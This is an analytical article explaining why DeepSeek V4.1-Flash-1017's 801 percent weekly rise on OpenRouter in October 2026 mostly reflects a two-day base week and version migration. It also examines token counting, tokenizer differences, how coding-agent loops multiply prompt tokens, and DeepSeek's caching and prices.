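# DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 801 percent weekly rise on OpenRouter in October 2026

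## What OpenRouter reported and how it counts tokens

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots and coding assistants. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 10 September 2026 and an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. In the week of 19 to 25 October, the updated version processed 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models and publishes a ranking of the most-used ones. Tokens are the words or parts of words that models read and write, and companies bill by them. V4.1-Flash-1017's total was 801 percent higher than the week before and put it first in the ranking, followed by four more Chinese entries.

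宋 (2026) calculated the figures from OpenRouter's data in *DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量，登顶全球第一*, published on Monday 26 October in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The total for the whole service was 188 trillion tokens, 14.6 percent more than the week before. A day later, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported the same ranking and total in English.

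| Rank | Model | Maker | Tokens, 19–25 October | Change on the week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 33.6 trillion | +801% |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 18 trillion | −45% |
| 3 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | MiniMax | 13.7 trillion | new |
| 4 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 13.2 trillion | +8% |
| 5 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | 8.97 trillion | +19% |

These five entries add up to about 87.5 trillion tokens, a little under half of all tokens on the service. The leader alone accounts for 18 percent of the service's total, an average of about 55 million tokens a second. The first two rows are versions of the same model, and one is rising while the other falls, which is a large part of the reason for the 801 percent rise.

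Both newspapers call these numbers "call volume" (调用量 in Chinese), but the ranking counts tokens, regardless of how many calls they came in. A call is a single request to a model, and OpenRouter's data sort requests into length classes that run from a thousand tokens to ten million. National Business Daily also presents the 188 trillion tokens as the total for AI models worldwide, but that figure covers only OpenRouter and leaves out whatever developers send directly to the model makers.

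### The service, the model and its versions

OpenRouter started in 2023. Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenRouter*, describes it as a marketplace that gives developers and companies access to more than 400 models through a single API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers can switch models by changing the name in the request and leaving the rest of the program alone, so the ranking can move quickly.

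When OpenRouter announced a $113 million investment round in May 2026, led by Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG, it reported traffic of 25 trillion tokens a week. Five months later, one model alone was processing more than that. Yicai Global reported that the October total was up 34-fold from 5.51 trillion a year earlier. The total reached 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

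OpenRouter mostly acts as a go-between for customers and providers, the companies that run models on their own servers and answer requests. A provider may not have made the model it runs. DeepSeek's best-known models have open weights, which means the company publishes their parameters, the numbers set by training, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Several providers can then offer the same model at different prices and speeds. A model without open weights is available only from its maker and the maker's partners.

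The "1017" in the leading entry stands for 17 October. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) identifies the entry as that day's snapshot, or dated version, of the model and lists DeepSeek itself as the company serving it. The second entry in the table is the launch version of 10 September. In September, 宋 (2026) reported in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* that DeepSeek had advertised the launch version as better at programming and agent work, and as ahead of its V4-Pro model in performance, cost and speed. The October snapshot builds on the launch version, with improvements in reasoning, programming, automation and visual tasks.

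An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, until it has finished a task. a16z's *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter traffic by a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, describes a loop in which the model makes a plan, fetches information with its tools, revises what it has written and repeats. OpenRouter also ranks apps that opt in to usage tracking. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed Hermes Agent first, an open-source agent that runs persistently and remembers earlier sessions, followed by Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

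### From one request to the count

Suppose a developer runs a programming agent on V4.1-Flash-1017. The agent sends OpenRouter a request containing the model's name and a text prompt. The prompt is usually much longer than the latest question because it also includes the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, the conversation so far and perhaps a file or two.

OpenRouter then picks a provider. Many providers use prompt caching, which means they temporarily store the results of processing a text so that the same text costs less when it is sent again. If an earlier request in the conversation used a cache, OpenRouter normally sends the next request to the same provider, as long as that provider charges less for cached text than for new text. If that provider is unavailable, OpenRouter uses the next-best one. Developers can also set the order of providers themselves.

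The provider's software splits the prompt into tokens. The model reads these prompt tokens and writes its reply in tokens that OpenRouter calls completion tokens. The provider sends the reply back through OpenRouter to the agent, along with a count of the tokens in the prompt and the reply. OpenRouter stores separate figures for prompt, completion, cached and reasoning tokens, as reported by the provider.

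OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* includes a sample record of a request with 10,339 prompt tokens, 10,318 of them from the cache, and a 60-token reply. The record's total is 10,399 tokens, although only 21 input tokens were new to the provider and the reply was about the length of a short paragraph. This is an illustration from a manual, so the proportions may not be typical, but an agent sends this sort of request when it returns to a long conversation with one small addition.

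From there the tokens go into the ranking, under rules that OpenRouter prints next to it:

- OpenRouter adds prompt tokens and completion tokens together. A token that the model reads weighs as much as a token that it writes.
- It sorts the tokens into daily totals by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Beijing is eight hours ahead, so a request sent there at seven on a Monday morning belongs to Sunday.
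- It totals each variant of a model separately. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash in third place is a different entry from the paid one, just as the two V4.1-Flash versions are different entries.
- It removes requests that a user or an app keeps private before it adds anything up. OpenRouter gives no figure for these, so actual traffic is larger than the ranking by an unknown amount.
- "This week" means the seven most recent complete days, and the percentage compares them with the seven days before.

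The last rule means that the week moves forward every day. National Business Daily published shortly after noon in Beijing on a Monday, when Sunday was the last complete day, so the moving week happened to match the calendar week. A slightly later version of the table showed V4.1-Flash-1017 at 35.4 trillion tokens, a rise of 382 percent, and GLM 5.3 Flash had overtaken the free MiniMax model for third place. Both tables were correct, so any figure quoted from this ranking needs a date.

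The totals are a full count, not an estimate from a sample. OpenRouter uses samples for some other charts, such as those that break traffic down by subject, and labels those figures as estimates. It also releases the daily totals as a dataset, described in *Daily token totals for top 50 models*. The dataset lists the 50 most-used models of each day and combines the rest in one more row. The chart at the top of the rankings page names only nine models and groups the rest under "Others".

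### Cached input and hidden reasoning

OpenRouter's ranking rules do not mention cached tokens, but two pieces of indirect evidence together strongly suggest that they count in full. First, OpenRouter defines the ranking total as prompt tokens plus completion tokens, and the sample record above includes the 10,318 cached tokens in the prompt figure. Second, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville used OpenRouter's request logs to compare requests to two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The longest prompts had grown by 108,559 tokens on average, 100,410 of them cached and 8,149 uncached. Since the cached and uncached tokens add up to the total, the prompt count in the logs must include cached text.

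If that reading is correct, a cached token counts as much toward a model's rank as an uncached one. In September, DeepSeek charged 0.02 yuan per million cached input tokens for the launch version at off-peak hours and 1 yuan per million uncached ones, so a developer could buy fifty times as many cached tokens for the same money.

A similar question is whether the ranking counts hidden reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenRouter calls the tokens used for this reasoning tokens. Developers can have them left out of the reply, and some models never reveal them. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, they count as output, and developers pay for them whether or not they are returned. In an extreme example from the guide, a request returns 302 completion tokens, of which 301 are reasoning and only one is visible answer. Since the ranking adds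 up completion tokens, it should count all 302. This too is an inference, because the ranking rules do not mention reasoning either.

It is hard even to infer how the ranking counts one kind of tool-using request, in which OpenRouter may call the model several times before it returns a single response. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* explains that the main token figures in that response can cover only the last call, while the logs hold a separate row for each call and the developer pays for all of them. The ranking presumably draws on the logs, which would mean it includes tokens missing from those main figures, but OpenRouter does not say this explicitly.

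### Whose tokens they are

OpenRouter says that each provider counts tokens with its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and that OpenRouter uses the count the provider returns. According to the dataset's documentation, tokens in different providers' rows are not directly comparable.

The differences are considerable. Playcode, a company that sells access to many of these models, ran identical files through several makers' tokenizers, mostly with the makers' own counting tools. The table uses the results in Playcode's *Real price of frontier models* (2026); two of the GPT figures are calculated from the ratios given there.

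| The same text | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prose, 379 characters | 433 tokens | 300 tokens | 256 tokens |
| English prose, 2,115 characters | 636 tokens | about 454 tokens | 459 tokens |
| TypeScript program code, 2,888 characters | 1,178 tokens | about 681 tokens | 789 tokens |

A single conversion rate between companies' tokens would not fix this, because the right rate depends on what people use the models for. Gemini's tokenizer needs the fewest tokens for the Chinese text, and GPT's needs the fewest for the program code. DeepSeek is missing from the table because Playcode had only rough estimates for it, so these measurements cannot show whether a DeepSeek token holds more or less text than a Claude token.

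A maker can also change its tokenizer between models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. Summerville followed users who had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, over more than a million requests, and found that comparable text took 32 to 45 percent more tokens on the new version, depending on prompt length. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same text through both tokenizers and got 1.46 times as many tokens from the newer one. A model's token total can therefore rise by a third or more even if its users send the same text.

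OpenRouter could have avoided some of this by basing its public ranking on its own token counts instead of the providers'. It records its own count for every request using a crude method called QuadChars, which counts every four ordinary Latin letters, digits or punctuation marks as one token and every other character, such as a Chinese one, as a full token. "Snapshot" comes to two tokens and 中国模型 ("Chinese models") to four. The method treats all models alike, though it inflates the count for Chinese text. Summerville needed it as a fixed measure for the Claude comparison.

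So the narrow gaps in the October table mean little. Third and fourth place are 4 percent apart, much less than most of the differences between tokenizers that Playcode found, and MiniMax and Z.ai may well split text into tokens differently. The first-place ranking is more reliable because V4.1-Flash-1017 had nearly twice the tokens of the runner-up, DeepSeek's own earlier version of the same model, and about two and a half times those of the highest-ranked model from another company. Differences between companies' tokenizers don't affect the 801 percent figure, which compares one model with itself, as long as DeepSeek kept the same tokenizer for the snapshot from one week to the next.

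## Why the weekly rise came out at 801 percent

The 801 percent rise compares a full week of V4.1-Flash-1017 with a base week in which the model was available for only two days. DeepSeek released it on Saturday 17 October, and the base week ended the next day. Average daily use still grew by about 157 percent between the two weeks. Much of that growth replaced use of the launch version. Use of the V4.1-Flash line, which combines the two versions, grew by about 41 percent.

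### Two days against seven

A rise of 801 percent means that the new total is 9.01 times the old one, so the old total was 33.6 trillion ÷ 9.01, or about 3.73 trillion tokens. As a check, OpenRouter's rankings page on 27 October listed 42.7 trillion tokens for the model over the previous thirty days, which covered its whole existence. Subtracting the 33.6 trillion of 19 to 25 October and the 5.42 trillion of 26 October leaves 3.68 trillion for the release weekend, which matches the first result to within rounding.

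Over two days, 3.73 trillion tokens is an average of about 1.9 trillion a day. In the week that followed, the average was 4.8 trillion a day, or 2.57 times as much. The rest of the increase is a matter of the calendar, because the later week had seven days of traffic and the base had two:

9.01 = 7/2 × 2.57

Even if developers' daily use of the model had stayed at its first-weekend level, the ranking would have shown a rise of 250 percent.

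The daily figure of 157 percent probably also overstates the growth a little, because the model was out for only part of 17 October and many developers would not have heard of it yet. Both days fell on a weekend, but that seems to matter less, because a week later the model processed more tokens on the Sunday than on the following Monday.

宋's article gives the release date in the paragraph after the percentage but does not connect the two. To guard against inflated percentages, OpenRouter limits its list of trending models to those with at least a million tokens in the current week, which keeps out models with very little traffic. V4.1-Flash-1017 had more than 33 million times that minimum, and the safeguard does not check how many days of traffic the base contains.

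### A day later, 382 percent

The later version of the ranking, which shows a rise of 382 percent, compares 20 to 26 October with 13 to 19 October. Its base week therefore includes three days when the model was available, instead of two. The extra day was Monday 19 October, and there are two ways to calculate how much the model processed that day.

Two calculations give the same figure of 3.6 trillion tokens. The first uses the percentage. A rise of 382 percent to 35.4 trillion implies a base of 35.4 ÷ 4.82, or 7.34 trillion, which is 3.6 trillion more than the previous day's base. The second uses only totals. When the seven-day window moved forward, it lost 19 October and gained 26 October, for which OpenRouter lists 5.42 trillion tokens. The total went from 33.6 trillion to 35.4 trillion, so 19 October must have had 33.6 + 5.42 − 35.4, or 3.6 trillion.

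The same figures give a rough daily history of the model's first ten days:

| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| 17–18 October (average) | 1.9 trillion |
| 19 October | 3.6 trillion |
| 20–24 October (average) | 4.8 trillion |
| 25 October | 5.8 trillion |
| 26 October | 5.4 trillion |

A single Monday nearly doubled the base for the comparison, so the published percentage fell by more than half even though the weekly total rose by 5 percent.

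Moving the window back a day would have made the rise larger. For the seven days to 24 October, the base would have contained only the release day. If that day had half of the weekend's tokens, the rise would have been close to 1,500 percent, which OpenRouter prints as ">999%". For the seven days to 23 October, there would have been no base, and OpenRouter marks such models "new". MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) moved from "new" in the table of 26 October to ">999%" a day later.

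By 1 November, both weeks in the comparison were complete. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一*, a weekly column on a Chinese technology news site, reported a rise of 43 percent. In nine days, the figure for the model would have gone from "new" to more than 999 percent, 801 percent, 382 percent and finally 43 percent, while its weekly total rose throughout.

### The two versions together

In the week of the 801 percent rise, the launch version fell by 45 percent to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 32.7 trillion the week before. 中财网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash调用量登顶 AI算力需求持续升温* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, gives 32.8 trillion, or 20 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. With that figure, the whole comparison looks like this:

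| | 12–18 October | 19–25 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 3.7 trillion | 33.6 trillion | +801% |
| Launch version | 32.8 trillion | 18.0 trillion | −45% |
| V4.1-Flash line | 36.5 trillion | 51.6 trillion | +41% |
| Rest of OpenRouter | 127.5 trillion | 136.4 trillion | +7% |
| All of OpenRouter | 164 trillion | 188 trillion | +15% |

The V4.1-Flash line already made up more than a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic, but that week it still grew about six times as fast as everything else on the service and accounted for 15 of the 24 trillion tokens OpenRouter gained.

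The 41 percent rise is also much more stable than the 801 percent rise. In the figures from a day later, the line has 52.8 trillion tokens against a base of about 36.8 trillion, a rise of 43 percent. The launch version was available for the whole base week in both windows, so one more day for the snapshot hardly changes the line's percentage rise.

The line's growth of about two fifths is measured from a weak week, however. The launch version processed 32.8 trillion tokens that week, a drop of 19.9 percent, so it must have processed about 41 trillion in the week of 5 to 11 October. The arrival of the snapshot explains only part of this drop, because the two versions together were still 11 percent below the earlier figure. Measured from 5 to 11 October, the line grew by about 26 percent in two weeks. I would not conclude much more from the October figures than that the line grew by a quarter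 to two fifths, depending on the starting week.

Yicai Global reported that DeepSeek's models had now led the ranking for three weeks in a row, so the launch version was already first before the new snapshot came out. If OpenRouter had listed both versions as one entry, the table of 26 October would have had the same leader, with more tokens and a far smaller percentage rise.

### How traffic moved to the new version

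Between the two weeks, the launch version lost 14.8 trillion tokens and the snapshot gained 29.9 trillion. Even if every lost token went to the snapshot, the switch would explain only about half of its gain.

The daily figures suggest that traffic moved from the launch version to the snapshot before total traffic grew. The launch version's seven-day total fell from 18 to 17.4 trillion tokens when the window dropped 19 October and added 26 October, a day with 2.21 trillion, so it processed about 2.8 trillion on 19 October. A similar calculation with the base weeks gives roughly 6 trillion for Monday 12 October, before the update. The launch version therefore lost more than half its daily traffic between the two Mondays, while the snapshot reached 3.6 trillion. Together they processed about 6.4 trillion tokens on 19 October, hardly more than the launch version alone a week earlier, and 7.6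 trillion on 26 October. The 12 October figure rests on a rounded percentage and could be off by a few hundred billion tokens, but the order of events is fairly clear.

OpenRouter documents part of how the switch happened. Its page for the snapshot states that DeepSeek serves it under the API name `deepseek-flash`, which has no version number. OpenRouter's page for the launch version, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), also lists an alias called "DeepSeek Flash Latest", which always redirects to the newest model in the Flash family. Developers who use the alias move to each new version automatically.

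The share of traffic that moved this way is unknown because OpenRouter does not publish a total for the alias. The page with the alias dates from 23 November, so the alias may not have existed on 17 October.

A DoNews columnist goes further than these documents, describing the snapshot's growth as largely a "version migration" and giving three reasons: developers could keep their code because DeepSeek had kept the old entry point, the new version was better at programming and using tools, and it was cheap, especially for agents that repeatedly send the same text.

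The first reason fits DeepSeek's own service better than OpenRouter. Developers who call DeepSeek directly and ask for `deepseek-flash` get the new version without changing their code, but those who ask OpenRouter for the launch version by name should still get the launch version. On 23 November, 29 providers, not including DeepSeek, were offering that version on OpenRouter. To switch, most developers using the launch version there would have had to change the model's name or use the alias, unless the maker of their app did it for them. Many evidently did neither, since the launch version was still processing more than 13 trillion tokens a week at the end of November.

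The column also reports that the snapshot gained 14.5 trillion tokens in the week it covers, 26 October to 1 November, while the launch version lost 3.1 trillion. Migration from the launch version could therefore account for at most about a fifth of the gain. The column's description fits the release weekend and the Monday after it much better.

The remaining gain may have come from new work, from existing users who sent more, or from users who switched from competing models. Usage of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, for example, fell by about 3.9 trillion tokens in the week of 19 to 25 October. OpenRouter's public totals do not track users between models, so they cannot show where that usage went.

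### Short base weeks in August and September

DeepSeek's two previous Flash releases had produced large percentage rises in the same way. On Friday 31 July, the company released V4-Flash-0731, the finished version of a model it had previewed in April as V4-Flash-0423. In the week of 3 to 9 August, the new version processed 8.83 trillion tokens, a rise of 570 percent, according to *中国AI大模型调用量连续十五周领跑* (2026) in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The preview fell by 19 percent to 5.88 trillion. *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*, from the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻), gives the preview's total for the base week as 7.22 trillion.

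V4.1-Flash came out on Thursday 10 September. 宋 reported 15.8 trillion tokens for it in the week of 14 to 20 September, up 219 percent, while V4-Flash-0731 fell 18 percent to 9.44 trillion.

The next table separates the effect of the calendar from growth in daily use for all three releases. The fourth column shows the rise each model would have had if its daily use had not changed. The last column adds the version each one replaced.

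| New version | Days in base week | Published rise | Rise with constant daily use | Rise in daily average | Rise with predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-0731 | 3 | 570% | 133% | 187% | 72% |
| V4.1-Flash, launch version | 4 | 219% | 75% | 82% | 53% |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 2 | 801% | 250% | 157% | 41% |

Models with fewer days in their base week had larger published percentage rises. The October rise was the highest of the three published figures, but growth was the lowest of the three once the predecessor is included. V4.1-Flash's daily average also rose less than V4-Flash-0731's did in August.

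In tokens, though, the October rise was the largest. The combined usage of each new version and its predecessor rose in one week by about 6 trillion tokens for the August release, nearly 9 trillion for September and 15 trillion for October. OpenRouter's total usage had grown from 57 trillion tokens a week at the end of July to 164 trillion in mid-October, so each version was released when the platform had more traffic than at the previous release.

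September is the least exact of these comparisons because V4.1-Flash was a new generation with a different architecture, and developers who tried it may not have come from V4-Flash. The other models on OpenRouter lost about 6 percent of their tokens that week, so V4.1-Flash probably took some traffic from them. The launch version then kept growing after the launch effect had passed, from 15.8 trillion tokens in the week ending 20 September to about 41 trillion in the week ending 11 October.

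### From 33.6 to 100 trillion tokens a week

From the end of October, the snapshot's percentages no longer had a short base. The weekly totals are below, in trillions of tokens:

| Week | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Launch version | V4.1-Flash line | Rest of OpenRouter | 1017's share of OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 October | 33.6 | 18.0 | 51.6 | 136.4 | 18% |
| 26 October–1 November | 48.1 | 14.9 | 63.0 | 131.0 | 25% |
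| 2–8 November | 56.0 | 17.6 | 73.6 | 136.4 | 27% |
| 9–15 November | 59.2 | 15.5 | 74.7 | 136.3 | 28% |
| 16–22 November | 65.0 | 15.4 | 80.4 | 129.6 | 31% |
| 23–29 November | 100.0 | 13.5 | 113.5 | 138.5 | 40% |

Most of the snapshot's totals come from National Business Daily. *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席* (新浪财经, 2026) carried the newspaper's figure for the first full week of November. *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉* (宋, 2026) and *中国大模型周调用量连续30周全球第一* (宋, 2026) supplied the next two. The 48.1 trillion figure is from DoNews and is consistent with the 17 percent rise that the newspaper gave for the following week.

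The record of 100 trillion tokens comes from 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It was more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. The launch version's 13.5 trillion for that week comes from an AI-written brief, 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026). The brief also gives a drop of 12 percent, which matches the newspaper's figure of 15.4 trillion for the week before. The launch version's 17.6 trillion for 2 to 8 November was calculated from the following week's drop.

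The 801 percent figure is a poor guide to the size of the increase in tokens. In one week at the end of November, the snapshot gained 35 trillion tokens, more than the 29.9 trillion it gained in the week of the 801 percent rise, but the published increase was only 54 percent.

Some of the percentages for 16 to 22 November are wrong. 宋 gives a rise of 16 percent for the snapshot and 8.25 percent for OpenRouter as a whole, as does 刘 (2026) in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. But the snapshot's 65 trillion was only 10 percent more than the previous week's 59.2 trillion, and OpenRouter's total fell from 211 to 210 trillion. The 16 percent matches a rise from the snapshot's 56 trillion in the week of 2 to 8 November, and the 8.25 percent matches a rise from OpenRouter's 194 trillion in the week before that. Both percentages seem to have been calculated from an outdated base.

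The totals may be off by a few percent. 刘 also cites OpenRouter's thirty-day figure for the snapshot, 226 trillion tokens up to 22 November. This should be larger than the sum of the weekly totals from 26 October to 22 November, because it includes two more days in October, but the weekly totals add up to 228 trillion. One of these numbers must be slightly wrong, though the error is far too small to affect the trend.

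Yicai reported more than sevenfold growth in that thirty-day figure. This comparison also inflated the growth, because the model was available for only the last week of the previous thirty days.

### What drove the later growth

Migration from the launch version cannot explain the rise to 100 trillion tokens. Between the weeks of 19 to 25 October and 23 to 29 November, the launch version's weekly usage fell by 4.5 trillion tokens, while the snapshot's rose by 66.4 trillion. The launch version's usage also grew during one week in early November.

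DeepSeek's older models had little usage left to lose to V4.1-Flash. The two V4-Flash versions together processed about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of October, according to the DoNews column. Two weeks later, their weekly total was about 5.5 trillion, based on the company total in DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*.

Traffic on the rest of OpenRouter grew slightly, from 136.4 trillion tokens in the October week to 138.5 trillion at the end of November. Over the same five weeks, OpenRouter's weekly total rose by 64 trillion tokens, and the two versions of V4.1-Flash accounted for about 62 trillion of that. Some customers may have left competitors for DeepSeek, but if so, other traffic replaced theirs.

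刘 attributes the growth of Chinese models to cost, arguing that companies care more about whether a model can finish a task cheaply as they build AI into their daily work. 刘 cites UBS Securities, which sees customers moving this year from caring only about capability to caring about return on spending. This is a plausible reason for DeepSeek's popularity in general, but it does not explain the timing. DeepSeek's model was cheap both in the second week of November, when the V4.1-Flash line grew by less than 2 percent, and in the last week, when the line grew by 41 percent.

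A change in price or supply would fit the timing better, and some evidence points to one. On the day the snapshot was released, DeepSeek was its only provider on OpenRouter and charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. By 23 November, the lowest prices OpenRouter listed for it were $0.006 for input and $0.50 for output. The launch version had the same lowest prices, from a provider called Relace. Since the snapshot has open weights, Relace or a similar provider had probably begun to run it.

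The lower input price may have mattered less to agents than it seems, because an agent in a long conversation sends mostly cached text, which is priced separately. Relace charged $0.005 per million cached tokens for the launch version, while DeepSeek had offered the snapshot at $0.003 on its first day. Running an agent with a long cached history could therefore have cost more at Relace, even though it had the lowest input price. It is also unclear when the cheaper offer appeared, so its link to the record week is a guess.

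Another possibility is that a few large apps made the snapshot their default model. The top-ranked app, Hermes Agent, used 13 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to DoNews. Moving all of that traffic to the snapshot would have supplied little more than a third of the 35 trillion tokens that the snapshot gained at the end of the month, so several large apps would have had to switch, or their users would have had to give them much more work. DeepSeek released no new version of V4.1-Flash in the week of the jump that could explain it, and neither 刘 nor 金融界 connects the jump with any particular event.

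## How agents turn one task into millions of tokens

An agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every step, so a programming task can use millions of tokens even if all the text would fit in one book. DeepSeek charges very little for the repeated text, but OpenRouter's ranking appears to count it in full, which gives models that do a lot of agent work very large totals.

### The agent loop

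Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The work then goes like this:

1. The agent sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the developer's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that asks the agent to do something, such as run the test.
3. The agent runs the test and adds both the model's reply and the test's output to the end of the conversation.
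4. The agent sends the whole conversation back, now a little longer, and the model asks for the next thing, perhaps a look at one of the files.
5. This continues until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool call.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the agent has to resend everything each time. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out that anything the model writes therefore counts once as output and again as input in every later call.

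*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published logs of how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. For each request, the agents on average called the model 8.8 times, made 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. In Claude Code, more than 80 percent of the tool calls were for running commands, reading files or editing files. A session, or continuous conversation, contained 9.2 requests on average, and each request included the history of those before it.

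### A session of 50 turns

For example, an agent might start with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and call the model 50 times. Each call, or turn, would add 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which 500 are the model's writing and 1,500 are tool output.

| Turn | Prompt tokens in this turn | Sent in an earlier turn | Total prompt tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 20,000 | 42,000 |
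| 10 | 38,000 | 36,000 | 290,000 |
| 25 | 68,000 | 66,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 116,000 | 3,450,000 |

By the end, the model has processed 3.45 million prompt tokens and generated 25,000 completion tokens. The last prompt contains everything the agent has sent, so only 118,000 of the prompt tokens were new when sent, and the other 3.33 million were repeats.

For a session of n turns that starts with S tokens and adds g tokens per turn, the total is:

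prompt tokens = n × S + g × n(n − 1)/2

The first part is the starting prompt, which the agent sends n times, for a total of 1 million tokens here. The second part is the accumulated history, which comes to 2.45 million tokens and grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The two parts are equal at turn 21, and after that the history is larger. A session of 100 turns would use 11.9 million prompt tokens, about three and a half times as many as a session of 50.

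*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also describes the growth as quadratic. Bai, Huang and colleagues call it exponential in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), but exponential growth would require each turn to add more than the last, in proportion to the length of the conversation.

The numbers in the example are realistic for everyday programming. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) gives a median starting prompt of 19,000 tokens for sessions in the TraceLab logs. In those sessions, the conversation typically grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step, and the model wrote an average of 523. The average session used about 12.9 million prompt tokens, nearly four times as many as the example, although a few very long sessions pull that average up. Half of all sessions had 15 or fewer steps that followed a tool call.

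Benchmark tasks are smaller. In public runs of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software bugs, *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* found a median of 42 calls but only about 350 new tokens per turn.

The history can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When the history gets close to that limit, many agents replace it with a summary and start accumulating again. Zhu and colleagues found this in 9.7 percent of sessions. It was four times as common in Codex as in Claude Code, which they link to Codex's shorter context. V4.1-Flash has a window of about a million tokens, which would take more than 500 turns to fill at the example's rate of growth.

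### Extra turns and extra words

Because part of the prompt total grows with the square of the number of turns, a model that takes a few more turns to finish uses many more tokens. If the example took 60 turns instead of 50, prompt tokens would rise by 37 percent, to 4.74 million.

Agents often use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times each, with the same agent program. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on problems that all eight models solved, so it wasn't due to differences in problem difficulty. Even with the same model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

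The extra tokens often did not improve accuracy, which rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. In the high-token runs, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. A model that repeats work this way can therefore rise faster in a token ranking than one that solves the problem directly.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis called V4.1-Flash "very verbose". In the firm's test, which 宋 cites, the model used about 89,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 62,000 for V4-Flash-0731. In the 50-turn example, writing 44 percent more per turn would raise the session's total by only about 8 percent, even if the agent re-sent every word, so wordiness alone is a weak explanation for the model's token count unless the model also takes more turns.

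### How prompt caching works

When a model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to refer back to that token later. These stored numbers are called the KV cache. Without prompt caching, the provider discards the KV cache after each reply and recalculates it on the next turn, even though almost all of the prompt is the same. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache, loads it when the same text appears again, and calculates only the new part.

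A new prompt has to match the saved text from the first token onward, because the numbers computed for each token depend on everything before it. Agents' prompts usually do match, since agents mostly add text at the end. But an agent that puts the current time at the top of its instructions would change the beginning of every prompt and lose most of the benefit.

According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, caching is on for all users, and DeepSeek saves a copy at the end of each user input and each model output. If the next request begins with all of that text, DeepSeek takes that part from the cache, which it calls a cache hit. A request that shares only its first half with an earlier one doesn't get a hit, but DeepSeek then recognises the common beginning and saves it separately so that a third request can use it. DeepSeek doesn't guarantee hits, and it usually deletes unused copies after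 a few hours to a few days.

Caching also saves time. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* measured a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single AMD chip. With a conversation of 21,600 tokens, the chip took about 2 seconds to process the prompt after a cache miss and about 0.15 seconds after a hit. Over 50 calls of that length, an agent would save about 90 seconds if every call hit the cache rather than missed.

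### What the session costs at DeepSeek

DeepSeek charges separate prices for new input, cached input and output, all in dollars per million tokens. *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, a blog post from the launch, lists them next to the previous model's prices.

| | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, peak | V4-Flash-0731, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.22 |
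| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.007 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 | $0.66 |

According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. In Beijing, these are 09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00, which correspond to the working day with a lunch break. The lower rates apply during the other 133 hours of the week.

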